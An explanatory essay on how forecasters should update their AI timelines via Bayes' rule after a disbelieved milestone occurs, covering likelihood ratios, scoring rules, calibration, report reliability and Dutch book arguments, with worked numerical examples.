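# Bayesian Updating After Strongly Disbelieved Events in AI Forecasting

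## Bayes' rule and the forecaster who said "very unlikely"

In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters, people chosen for their strong records in forecasting contests, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the results. A disbelieved event is one that a forecaster gave a very low probability, roughly under 10 per cent, and that then occurred. The practical question is how the event should affect the forecaster's other predictions, especially about the larger changes that AI might bring.

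The usual tool for answering it is Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities in light of evidence using a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes. The arithmetic is short, but forecasters who accept it can still disagree widely because they use different numbers.

### Milestones, breakthroughs and timelines

A milestone, such as the Olympiad medal, is an observable achievement short of the event that forecasters mainly care about. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses another, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The breakthrough is the larger event, such as transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect rivals that of the industrial revolution.

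A forecaster's timelines are a probability distribution over the date of the breakthrough. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Forecasters also keep such distributions for milestones. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, one member of the AI Futures Project moved their median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028.

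*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a large expert survey with a median estimate of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence". The same survey's estimate for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the technology, was 2116. A milestone could be highly relevant to one of these dates and barely relevant to the other, so it matters which breakthrough a forecaster has in mind.

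### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Bayesians treat a forecast as a degree of belief, or credence, which is how confident a particular person is given what that person knows. They do so because nobody can repeat the 2030s many times and count how often transformative AI appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links credence to betting. Someone with a credence of 2 per cent should find it acceptable to pay up to $2 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens. The link is loose, since a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price, but it gives the number a meaning without repeated trials.

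The prior is the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence is taken into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Between them stands the conditional probability, written P(H | E), the probability of a hypothesis H on the supposition that the evidence E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines it as a ratio:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above zero.

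The same definition, with H and E exchanged, makes P(H and E) equal to P(H) × P(E | H). Putting that product into the top of the fraction yields Bayes' rule in its ordinary form:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The rule also has an odds form, which is often easier to use. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and 2 per cent is odds of 1 to 49. Write Bayes' rule once for H and once for not-H, divide one line by the other, and P(E) cancels:

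P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds, on the left, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

In medicine the likelihood ratio often comes from data. A clinic can count how many sick patients and how many healthy ones test positive, so two doctors who disagree about whether a patient is ill can still agree about how good the test is. AI forecasters have no such counts, so they have to use judgement to estimate how probable an Olympiad medal was in a world heading for transformative AI by 2040 and how probable it was in a world not heading there.

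Strictly speaking, Bayes' rule only relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. Under a further principle, conditionalization, a person who learns E and nothing more should have a new probability for H equal to their old probability for H given E.

### An invented forecaster

Small numbers make the machinery easier to follow. Suppose a forecaster is waiting to see whether AI will reach some milestone before a set deadline, and holds three opinions:

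- The milestone has a 10 per cent chance.
- The breakthrough has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2040.
- If AI reaches the milestone, the breakthrough has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040.

These three opinions determine all the other probabilities. In 100 equally likely futures, the milestone occurs in 10, and the breakthrough follows by 2040 in half of those, or 5. The breakthrough occurs in 20 futures in all, so the other 15 must be among the 90 without the milestone.

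| Futures out of 100 | Breakthrough by 2040 | No breakthrough by 2040 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Milestone missed | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the deadline passes without the milestone, only the 90 futures in the middle row remain, and 15 of them contain the breakthrough. The forecaster's probability is then 15/90, or 16.7 per cent.

The likelihood ratio comes from reading down the columns. The milestone occurs in 5 of the 20 futures with the breakthrough (25 per cent) and in 5 of the 80 without it (6.25 per cent), so the ratio is 25 divided by 6.25, or 4. The prior odds on the breakthrough were 1 to 4, so multiplying by 4 gives even odds, which is the 50 per cent that the forecaster stated at the start.

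Missing the milestone is also evidence, though weaker. A miss has a probability of 75 per cent in futures with the breakthrough and 93.75 per cent in futures without it, a ratio of 0.8. Odds of 1 to 4 become odds of 1 to 5, which is again 16.7 per cent.

The update also shifts the forecaster's timelines. With a 20 per cent chance by 2040, the median date is after 2040. Once AI reaches the milestone, the chance by 2040 rises to 50 per cent, so the median moves to 2040.

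### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the deadline the forecaster does not know which way the update will go, but can work out the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is:

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 16.7% = 5% + 15% = 20%

The average is the probability the forecaster began with, and the agreement is no accident of these numbers. Every future in which H is true either contains E or does not, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E). Rewriting both terms with the definition of conditional probability gives

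P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. The theorem is a case of the law of total expectation. It is also called conservation of expected evidence, after an essay of that name by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

For the invented forecaster, reaching the milestone would raise the probability of the breakthrough by 30 percentage points, and missing it would lower the probability by 3.3 points. The rise is nine times as large as the fall because it is one ninth as likely, and the average update must be zero. The forecaster can therefore predict the likely direction of the next update, with a 90% chance of becoming slightly more sceptical about the breakthrough and a 10% chance of becoming much less sceptical.

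People break this rule easily. Suppose the forecaster agrees to go to 50 per cent if the milestone arrives but insists on staying at 20 if it doesn't. The expected forecast is then 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 20, or 23 per cent, and a forecaster who expects to average 23 should not be saying 20 today. Yudkowsky illustrates the error with an account from 1631 by the priest Friedrich Spee, who described how witch-hunters took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches would pretend to be virtuous. If either finding raises the probability of guilt, the other has to lower it.

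In AI forecasting, the small downward updates are easier to overlook than the large upward ones, because news outlets report a medal but usually not a deadline that passes without one. A forecaster who makes only the upward updates will grow more confident in the breakthrough even if milestones arrive exactly as often as expected.

### Was 2 per cent a mistake?

A forecaster who gave 2 per cent to an event that then happened was not necessarily wrong, because 2 per cent allows for the event happening. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether a forecaster who gave rain a 25 per cent chance has made an error if it then rains. This is hard to answer partly because we can usually compare the forecast only with whether the event happened. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, argues that we should rarely read a forecast as an estimate of some "true" probability.

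Many forecasts together are another matter. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events to which that person gives 2 per cent, about 2 in 100 happen in the long run, and likewise for every other figure. Take fifty independent events at 2 per cent each. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will more often than not have a failure to explain. Five or more such failures would be a serious warning, since their chance is only about 0.3 per cent. (AI milestones are seldom independent of one another, which makes clusters of failures more likely than this.)

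Good calibration is also a fairly weak standard. Foster and Vohra give the example of an event that occurs every second day. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern.

A scoring rule, which assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, is better at separating good forecasters from dull ones. The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) interprets the penalty as the amount of information one gains from seeing the event occur. A forecaster who gives an event a 2 per cent chance receives a penalty of 5.6 bits if it happens and 0.03 bits if it does not. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting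 site Metaculus uses this score, while Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not).

Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 2 per cent and says so expects to lose 0.14 bits on average. Saying 10 per cent to look cautious raises the expected loss to 0.22 bits, and saying 0.5 per cent to look bold raises it to 0.16. Saying 2 per cent was therefore the best answer for someone with that belief, whatever happened next. The score of one event cannot settle whether the person had good grounds for the belief.

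Over a long record, the logarithmic score connects directly to Bayes' rule. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the whole record divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose one forecaster gives each of fifty independent events a 2 per cent chance, and a rival gives each 10 per cent. The first forecaster scores better if two or fewer events occur, and the rival scores better if three or more do. If one event occurs, the first forecaster gave the record 13 times the probability the rival did. If five occur, the rival gave it 68 times the probability the first forecaster did.

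The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Nobel laureate Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to take small differences between small probabilities so seriously. The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. In a set of solar-flare forecasts that the paper examines, the Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score but had an infinite logarithmic score. For disbelieved events, though, forecasters disagree precisely about these small differences. When such an event happens, the Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.96 for a forecaster who said 2 per cent and 0.998 for one who said 0.1 per cent. The logarithmic penalties are 5.6 and 10 bits, a gap that reflects the first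 forecaster having thought the event twenty times as likely as the second did.

A single failure is still evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that a forecaster is well calibrated, and gives the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that events this forecaster puts at 2 per cent really happen 10 per cent of the time. If one such event happens, the likelihood ratio is 10:2 in favour of poor calibration. The odds on good calibration therefore fall from 9:1 to 9:5, and the observer's confidence drops from 90 per cent to about 64 per cent.

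## Why an improbable event may teach a great deal or almost nothing

Under Bayes' rule, the size of an update depends on how differently the rival hypotheses predicted the event, however improbable the event was overall. If an event had a 2 per cent chance whether or not a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the hypothesis's probability stays the same. The same is true if the event had a one-in-a-billion chance either way.

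### Rare hands and surprising hands

In bridge and whist, each player receives 13 cards. There are 635,013,559,600 possible hands, so whatever hand a player picks up had a probability of about 1 in 635 billion, but that alone doesn't make anyone suspect the dealer of cheating. Philosophy Now's *On Probability and Life's Little Miracles* makes the same point about a deal in which each player gets a complete suit. If the pack is properly shuffled, that deal is exactly as likely as any other specific deal.

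Suppose a player thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the dealer has stacked the pack to produce a chosen hand. The player then picks up an ordinary mixture of suits. A cheat would have no more reason to choose this hand than any other, so its probability was 1 in 635 billion whether or not the dealer cheated, and the suspicion stays at one in a million. Suppose instead that the player picks up thirteen spades and thinks a cheat would choose that hand one time in ten. A fair deal has the same 1 in 635 billion chance of producing it, so the likelihood ratio in favour of cheating is about 63.5 billion, and the one-in-a-million suspicion becomes odds of about 63,500 to 1 that the dealer cheated.

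The mathematician Warren Weaver separated the rare from the surprising in 1948. As Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, explain, Weaver counted an event as surprising if its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the other possible outcomes. A surprising event must be rare, but a rare event need not be surprising. Weaver's surprise index for outcome i is

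S = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

The surprise index is the probability one should expect, on average, to have given to whatever happens, divided by the probability of what did happen. With N equally likely outcomes, the index is always 1, however large N is. *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) contrasts this with the number of legs on a person chosen at random, where two legs give an index of about 1 and any other number gives a large one.

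On Weaver's surprise index, an event that was one of fifty equally likely outcomes, each with a 2 per cent chance, scores 1. An event with the same 2 per cent chance scores about 48 if the only alternative had a 98 per cent chance. Reaching a disbelieved milestone usually resembles the second case, because the forecaster had put most of the probability on a single alternative, that the milestone would be missed.

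Even so, a score of 48 does not establish that there is anything to learn. Take a fair fifty-sided die and someone who cares only about whether it lands on 17. With the outcomes divided into "17" and "not 17", a 17 scores 48, yet it is no reason to doubt the die. The index uses only the forecaster's own probabilities for the outcomes, and it changes with how the forecaster groups them. A high score is a good reason to look for a rival hypothesis that predicted the event better, but the update still has to come from the likelihood ratio. (Some formal models, such as the one in *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016), do let surprise itself change the rule of updating.)

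### The most that one event can do

There is, however, a limit on the update that depends only on the event's probability. Divide both sides of Bayes' rule by P(H):

P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E)

The left side is the factor by which the hypothesis grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the probability ratio. On the right, P(E | H) is itself a probability and cannot exceed 1, so

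P(H | E) / P(H) ≤ 1 / P(E)

Observing an event E can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability assigned to the event beforehand. The increase is that large only if the event was certain under the hypothesis. An event given a 10 per cent chance can therefore raise a hypothesis's probability at most tenfold, and one given a 2 per cent chance at most fiftyfold.

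Few hypotheses can get close to the fifty-fold limit. A hypothesis that made the event certain cannot have been more probable than the event, so only hypotheses that began at 2 per cent or less can rise fifty-fold. One that began at 20 per cent can rise at most fivefold, to 100 per cent. Decreases have no similar limit, because a hypothesis that ruled out the event falls to zero.

A hypothesis can also remain improbable after its probability rises enormously. One example is the hypothesis that the dealer stacked the pack to produce the ordinary hand that our card player picked up. It made the hand certain, so its probability grows by a factor of 635 billion. But a cheat might have chosen any other hand, so this hypothesis started with only a tiny share of the original one-in-a-million probability of cheating. After the increase, its probability is still only one in a million. Theories constructed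 after an event to fit it exactly often remain improbable for the same reason, because so many equally good theories would have fitted other outcomes that each deserved almost no probability beforehand.

The bound allows a wide range for a disbelieved milestone. Imagine three forecasters who all give a milestone a 2 per cent chance. They also give a 20 per cent chance to "fast progress", the hypothesis that AI is improving much faster than most people think. They differ only in how they connect the milestone to fast progress.

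| Forecaster | Chance of the milestone if progress is fast | Chance of the milestone if it is not | Probability of fast progress after the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| B | 6% | 1% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 100% |

In each row, the two chances, weighted by 20 and 80, average to 2 per cent, so a scoring rule would give the three forecasters the same penalty for the milestone. But under Bayes' rule, A should not change its probability of fast progress at all, while C should become certain of it. You can't work out how far a forecaster should move from the 2 per cent forecast alone.

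### Chance and ignorance

A forecaster may give an event a 2 per cent chance because they know the process well and regard the outcome as luck, as with the fifty-sided die. They may also do so because they don't know some fact that would largely settle the matter, such as how hard a task is for a computer. Philosophers and statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (or aleatory) and the second epistemic. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the difference with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is perfectly fair still cannot predict the next flip, and more practice flips will not help. If they don't know whether the coin is fair, they have a further uncertainty, which more flips will reduce.

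The two kinds can produce the same forecast but very different updates. In an example from the EA Forum's *Credal resilience*, a person has flipped coin A thousands of times and found it unbiased. Coin B may be biased, but the person has no idea in which direction. The reasonable probability of heads is 50 per cent for both. If each coin then lands heads four times in a row, the forecast for coin A barely moves, while the forecast for coin B rises by an amount that depends on the person's starting beliefs. If the person initially considered every possible bias of coin B equally likely, the forecast rises to five in six.

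Two forecasters can give an event the same small probability and learn very different amounts when it happens. Suppose one believes that every attempt at a difficult task has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. After a success, this forecaster still gives the next attempt 2 per cent. The other thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the task is within reach of current methods, in which case each attempt succeeds half the time, and a 96 per cent chance that it is out of reach. This forecaster also gives the first attempt 2 per cent, but a success proves that the task is within reach, so the forecast for the next attempt rises to 50 per cent.

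Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty also leads to errors before anything happens. *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its author's earlier argument that if running an AI system for a month has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. That is right only if the risk is an independent 5 per cent each month. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that the system is certain to cause disaster in its first month and a 95 per cent chance that it is completely safe, the five-year risk is still 5 per cent.

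A forecaster can test for the distinction that matters in updating by asking whether seeing one outcome would change the forecast for the next. It would for a coin of unknown bias but not for the die. This distinction holds even if, as some Bayesians believe, there is only one kind of uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that all uncertainty is personal, whether it comes from chance or from missing knowledge, and that the same sort of probability can describe both. Its example of missing knowledge is the 10,000th binary digit of pi, which is fixed even though hardly anyone knows it.

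Forecasters' uncertainty about AI milestones comes mostly from ignorance rather than luck. Luck plays some part, because an Olympiad committee may happen to choose problems that suit a machine, and the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. The larger unknowns are how difficult the task is for current methods and how quickly those methods are improving, and a success is evidence about both. Unlike a lucky dice roll, a success also leaves a company with a system it can run again the next day.

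Evidence also suggests that different milestones share causes. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed leading AI models' scores on a range of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. A single factor accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation, and a statistical check against random data found no second factor worth keeping. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one overall capability score predicts benchmark results well, though with exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. These studies compare models with one another and do not measure forecasters' errors. Still, if general ability drives most results, a forecaster who has underestimated it will probably be wrong about many milestones at once.

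*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, and the results fell far into the upper tails of their predictions. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Forecasters would have had nothing to learn from the first year's errors if those errors had been bad luck with a known process.

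### Alexander's case for small updates

The writer Scott Alexander makes the best-known argument for changing one's beliefs very little after an improbable event. His essay *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how much it matters whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic a person thought two theories equally likely. Under one, the chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic in a given decade is 33 per cent, and under the other it is 10 per cent. The person's overall forecast is the average, about 21 per cent.

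If Covid-19 did come from a laboratory, the likelihood ratio is 33 to 10. The person's confidence in the first theory rises from 50 to about 76 per cent, and the forecast for the next decade becomes

0.76 × 33% + 0.24 × 10% = 27.5%

If it did not, confidence in the first theory falls to about 42 per cent and the forecast falls to about 20 per cent. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a risk of 27.5 per cent should probably also ban it at 20 per cent, so the answer hardly affects the decision.

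The essay applies the same reasoning to terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a careful analyst could have used the record of smaller attacks to estimate how often an enormous one would occur, perhaps once in fifty years. After the attacks, the analyst could have noted that they were roughly consistent with this estimate and kept counter-terrorism spending the same.

Alexander also warns that large updates can cancel each other out. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX embarrassed the effective altruism movement, to which both Bankman-Fried and Alexander belonged. People told the movement to call out deceptive chief executives quickly and to insist on strong company boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, people gave the opposite advice, to make no accusations without firm proof and to beware of overly strong boards.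 Someone who learns as much as possible from each event will keep switching between the two sets of advice. An AI forecaster could do the same by shortening their timelines after every medal and lengthening them after every disappointing product.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the theories that go into it. The update from 50 to 76 per cent substantially changes the person's view of which theory is true. The forecast moves much less because the theories' own forecasts were never far apart. A second leak in the following decade would raise the forecast only to about 31 per cent, and no number of leaks could take it above 33, because the person has not considered any theory with a higher figure. Alexander recognises that repeated events call for a larger update, and says of a different example that two in a row would be reason to update.

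A later essay, Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, uses more sharply opposed theories. Under one theory, each new type of weapon that the West sends to Ukraine has a 2 per cent chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, while under the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass safely has learned very little, and should still give the first theory a 48.5 per cent probability. But a single nuclear response would rule out the second theory.

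### Do AI milestones fall under the exceptions?

Alexander allows several exceptions to the rule of small updates. An event may expose a deeper flaw in one's model, as when investigators find that an unexpected organisation has started to carry out attacks. An event may also have seemed so unlikely that a single instance requires a large update. For example, anyone who learns that King Charles is secretly a lizard alien should become more suspicious of Joe Biden. Other events are more like discoveries about how the world works than draws from a distribution, such as a spouse cheating at the first opportunity.

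Another exception is an event that affects what people do more than what they believe. A scandal can give people who already wanted reform a moment to act together, even if it tells them nothing new. Likewise, an AI winning a medal may prompt a government to act without giving well-informed forecasters any reason to change their forecast.

Whether a milestone belongs under the rule or the exceptions depends on where the low forecast came from. Take two forecasters who both give a milestone 2 per cent, and who expect another one of similar difficulty to follow:

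- The first is evenly divided between a theory that gives such milestones 3 per cent and one that gives them 1 per cent. After the milestone, the forecast for the next one is 2.5 per cent.
- The second is 98 per cent sure of a theory that gives such milestones 1 per cent, but keeps 2 per cent for a theory of much faster progress that gives them 51 per cent. After the milestone, the probability of the faster theory is 51 per cent, and the forecast for the next one is 26.5 per cent.

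Like Alexander's terrorism analyst, the first forecaster had a fairly settled idea of how often such things happen. The second had a main view but allowed a small probability that it was wrong, and about half of the 2 per cent came from that possibility.

Most forecasts of major AI milestones seem closer to the second kind. Forecasters had no long record of machines winning Olympiad golds from which to calculate a rate, so a low forecast had to rest on beliefs about how hard the problems were and how fast the systems were improving. A success is direct evidence against at least one of those beliefs. These milestones therefore fall mainly under Alexander's exceptions for deeper flaws and for discoveries about how the world works.

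The rule still covers much AI news. Companies release new models so often, and there are so many dozens of benchmarks, that a forecaster who expected several records a year can ignore most of them. Deadlines also matter. Someone who gave a milestone 2 per cent by 2025 but 60 per cent by 2027 already thought the task was probably within reach. Success by 2025 should change that person's view of the speed of progress, but much less than that of someone who expected the milestone after 2050.

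Alexander treats AI similarly when discussing warnings that have not yet come true. On this view, AI will become dangerous at some level of ability, and the chance that it has reached that level rises as systems improve. A forecaster should start with a rising probability curve and not abandon it just because the first few warnings were early. A forecaster with such a curve for milestones would expect most of them to happen eventually and would learn mainly from their timing.

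### When to doubt the report

All of these calculations assume that the event happened. A forecaster usually has only a report of it, and if the event was very improbable, the report may be more likely to be false than true.

In 1998 the BBC reported that each of the four hands at a whist table in Bucklesham, Suffolk, had contained a complete suit. Futility Closet's *Lightning Strikes* (2022) puts the odds against this in a random deal at about 2.2 × 10^27 to 1, and considers a misunderstanding or a false report vastly more likely, even though 55 people were in the hall. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, did a quick search of old newspapers and found reports of such deals in 1929, 1935, 1949, 1954, 1963, 1978 and 1998. When Sports Illustrated's *A very big deal at the ladies bridge club* (1963) covered one of them, bridge experts already suspected trickery because there were far too many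 reports. Futility Closet also cites the writer Martin Gardner's observation that people report four perfect hands more often than two, although two are more likely by chance.

The witnesses may have been telling the truth. The Aperiodical points out that whist players have to follow suit, so the cards come back to the dealer partly sorted, and a poor shuffle can leave much of that order in place. The report may therefore be true, and the mistake may be the assumption that the pack was random. Similarly, when an AI result astonishes a forecaster, either the announcement is wrong or the forecaster's model of AI progress is.

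Bayes' rule can weigh the first possibility. Suppose a company announces that its system has reached a milestone to which a forecaster gave 2 per cent. The forecaster thinks that if the system had really done it, there was a 95 per cent chance of such an announcement. If it had not, there was still a 1 per cent chance of one, because of a grading mistake, test questions that had leaked into the training data, or simple exaggeration. Then

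P(milestone | announcement) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.019 / 0.0288 ≈ 66%

The announcement is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 95, but it still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the milestone has not happened. If the forecaster had given an event a 20 per cent chance beforehand, the same kind of announcement would leave only a 4 per cent chance of error. Alexander gives the example that one eyewitness is enough to establish that a yellow car drove past but not that a flying saucer did.

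Until the forecaster knows more, other beliefs should move only part of the way to where they would be if the event were certain. Forecaster B in the table above would raise the probability of fast progress from 20 to 60 per cent if the milestone had definitely happened, and lower it to about 19 per cent if it definitely had not. With a 66 per cent chance that it happened, and assuming that the announcement matters only as evidence of the milestone, B's probability of fast progress should be about 46 per cent.

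Further reports help only if they are independent. Ten newspapers that repeat one press release add almost nothing. If the forecaster mistook a second article for separate evidence of the same strength, the probability would wrongly rise from 66 to over 99 per cent. AI forecasters risk making this mistake. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters use, found that repeated observations relied heavily on a small number of sources. It also found that evaluation methods changed over time and that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale, so an apparent jump in ability may partly reflect a change in the test.

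How much an improbable event teaches also depends on who chose it and when. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* observes that among about eight billion people, something with a one-in-a-billion chance per person each month will happen about eight times a month. News outlets pick out such cases, and many have odd causes, including hoaxes. The essay concludes that readers should sometimes refuse to believe a striking report, and should often learn nothing general from it even if it is true. This applies well to a strange anecdote about a chatbot, which someone has selected from an enormous number of conversations. It applies much less to a milestone that forecasters named years in advance, because nobody picked it afterwards as the most impressive of thousands of results.

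Alexander calls the strategy of doubting reports mathematically correct but prone to misfire. A forecaster can use a low prior to dismiss each new piece of evidence and never find out that the prior was wrong. To guard against this, the forecaster can estimate the rate of false announcements from the announcers' record and decide what check would settle the matter. Suppose outside examiners would confirm a real success 99 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. Their confirmation would raise the forecaster's probability that the success was real from 66 to about 97 per cent. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line leaves even less doubt, and the forecaster then has to re-examine the beliefs that made the event seem so unlikely.

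## Whether refusing to update is coherent

Forecasters often respond to a milestone by saying that it hasn't changed their minds. This can be coherent, meaning that their probabilities are consistent with one another, or it can contradict their earlier forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave the milestone a 10 per cent chance and the breakthrough by 2040 a 20 per cent chance, but put the breakthrough at 50 per cent if AI reached the milestone. If AI then reaches it and the forecaster still says 20 per cent without any other new evidence, that contradicts the earlier 50 per cent.

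### Reasons for staying at 20 per cent

The simplest defence of refusing to update is that the milestone was never relevant. If P(H | E) equalled P(H) all along, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not move. The invented forecaster can't use this defence, having put P(H | E) at 50 per cent, but others can. By conservation of expected evidence, though, if reaching the milestone would leave their forecast at 20 per cent, missing it must leave it there too. So someone who used to cite AI's weakness at mathematics as a reason to doubt the breakthrough cannot coherently call AI's later success at mathematics irrelevant.

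A forecaster may instead doubt the announcement, but doubt usually justifies updating less, not refusing to update. A forecaster who stays at exactly 20 per cent must still give the milestone the 10 per cent chance it had before the announcement, and so must treat the announcement as no evidence that the milestone was reached.

Some forecasters have already updated by the time a milestone arrives because they expected it. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells distinguishes the one-time rise in a person's confidence when they learn something from the lasting fact that it is part of their evidence. A forecaster who says a year after a milestone that it "changes nothing" may have already taken it into account.

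Whether a piece of evidence supports a theory also depends on what a person already knows. In Eells's example, a theory starts at a probability of 50 per cent. Learning E alone would raise it to 70, learning F alone to 90, and learning both to 80. E therefore supports the theory if it is learned first but counts against it if it is learned after F. For the same reason, a conditional probability that a forecaster wrote down three years before a milestone may be out of date.

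Other forecasters accept that the milestone happened but decide afterwards that it was less important than it sounded. This is coherent if they have learned more than the fact that it happened. Suppose the invented forecaster had thought that, if AI reached the milestone, there was a 60 per cent chance that a general-purpose system would do it and a 40 per cent chance that a specialised system, built only for that task, would. Suppose they also gave the breakthrough a 70 per cent chance in the first case and a 20 per cent chance in the second. Weighted by the chance of each case, these average to the original 50 per cent. If a specialised system reaches the milestone, the forecaster should say 20 per cent, as conditionalization requires. But the same opinions require a forecast of 70 per cent if a general-purpose system reaches it, so a forecaster who would have said 20 per cent in either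 case did not believe the original 50 per cent forecast.

A forecaster with no such reason may simply keep the old number. Once the milestone has happened, its probability is 1, so P(H) equals P(H | E). Anyone who still says "50 per cent given the milestone" and "20 per cent overall" is therefore incoherent at a single moment. Most people would notice this and drop the 50. Their present opinions would then be consistent with each other and conflict only with what they said before the milestone. Philosophers disagree about whether such a conflict is irrational.

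### A guaranteed loss

The best-known argument that refusing to update is irrational uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts as fair but that together guarantee a loss. In a Dutch strategy, the person accepts some of the bets before learning the evidence and others afterwards. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Paul Teller gave the first such argument for conditionalization in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis.

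Suppose the invented forecaster plans in advance to stay at 20 per cent if AI reaches the milestone, and a bookmaker knows this. The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. Before the deadline, the forecaster pays 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the breakthrough arrives by 2040. If AI misses the milestone, the deal is off and the bookmaker refunds the price.
2. The forecaster also pays 0.03 for a side bet that pays 0.30 if AI reaches the milestone. This is a fair price for something with a 10 per cent chance.
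3. If AI reaches the milestone, the bookmaker offers 0.20 to buy back the ticket. The forecaster now gives the breakthrough 20 per cent, so this also seems fair.

| | Milestone reached | Milestone missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the breakthrough | −0.50 + 0.20 = −0.30 | 0 |
| Side bet | −0.03 + 0.30 = +0.27 | −0.03 |
| Total | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The forecaster loses 0.03 whatever happens, and whether or not the breakthrough ever comes.

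The price of 0.50 in the first step follows from the forecaster's ordinary betting prices. The forecaster should pay 0.05 for a ticket that pays 1 if both the milestone and the breakthrough occur, since 5 of the 100 futures contain both. A ticket that pays 0.50 if AI misses the milestone is worth 0.45. Together the two tickets cost 0.50 and pay the same as the ticket with the refund in every outcome.

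In general, someone who plans to move to a probability q after learning E can be sure of losing

P(E) × |P(H | E) − q|

for each unit of the ticket's prize. The argument therefore applies just as well to overreaction. If the forecaster planned to jump to 80 per cent, the bookmaker would buy the ticket at 0.50 and sell it back at 0.80, again making a certain profit of 0.03. The formula also shows that the loss shrinks with the probability of the evidence. For a milestone with a 2 per cent chance, the same gap between 50 and 20 would cost only 0.006, so a forecaster could hold badly matched opinions about very unlikely events for years and hardly notice.

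The argument shows that, before the deadline, the forecaster values the same ticket in the same circumstances at both 0.50 and 0.20. One price comes from present opinions and the other from the plan. The bets reveal this inconsistency, which would exist even if no bookmaker exploited it.

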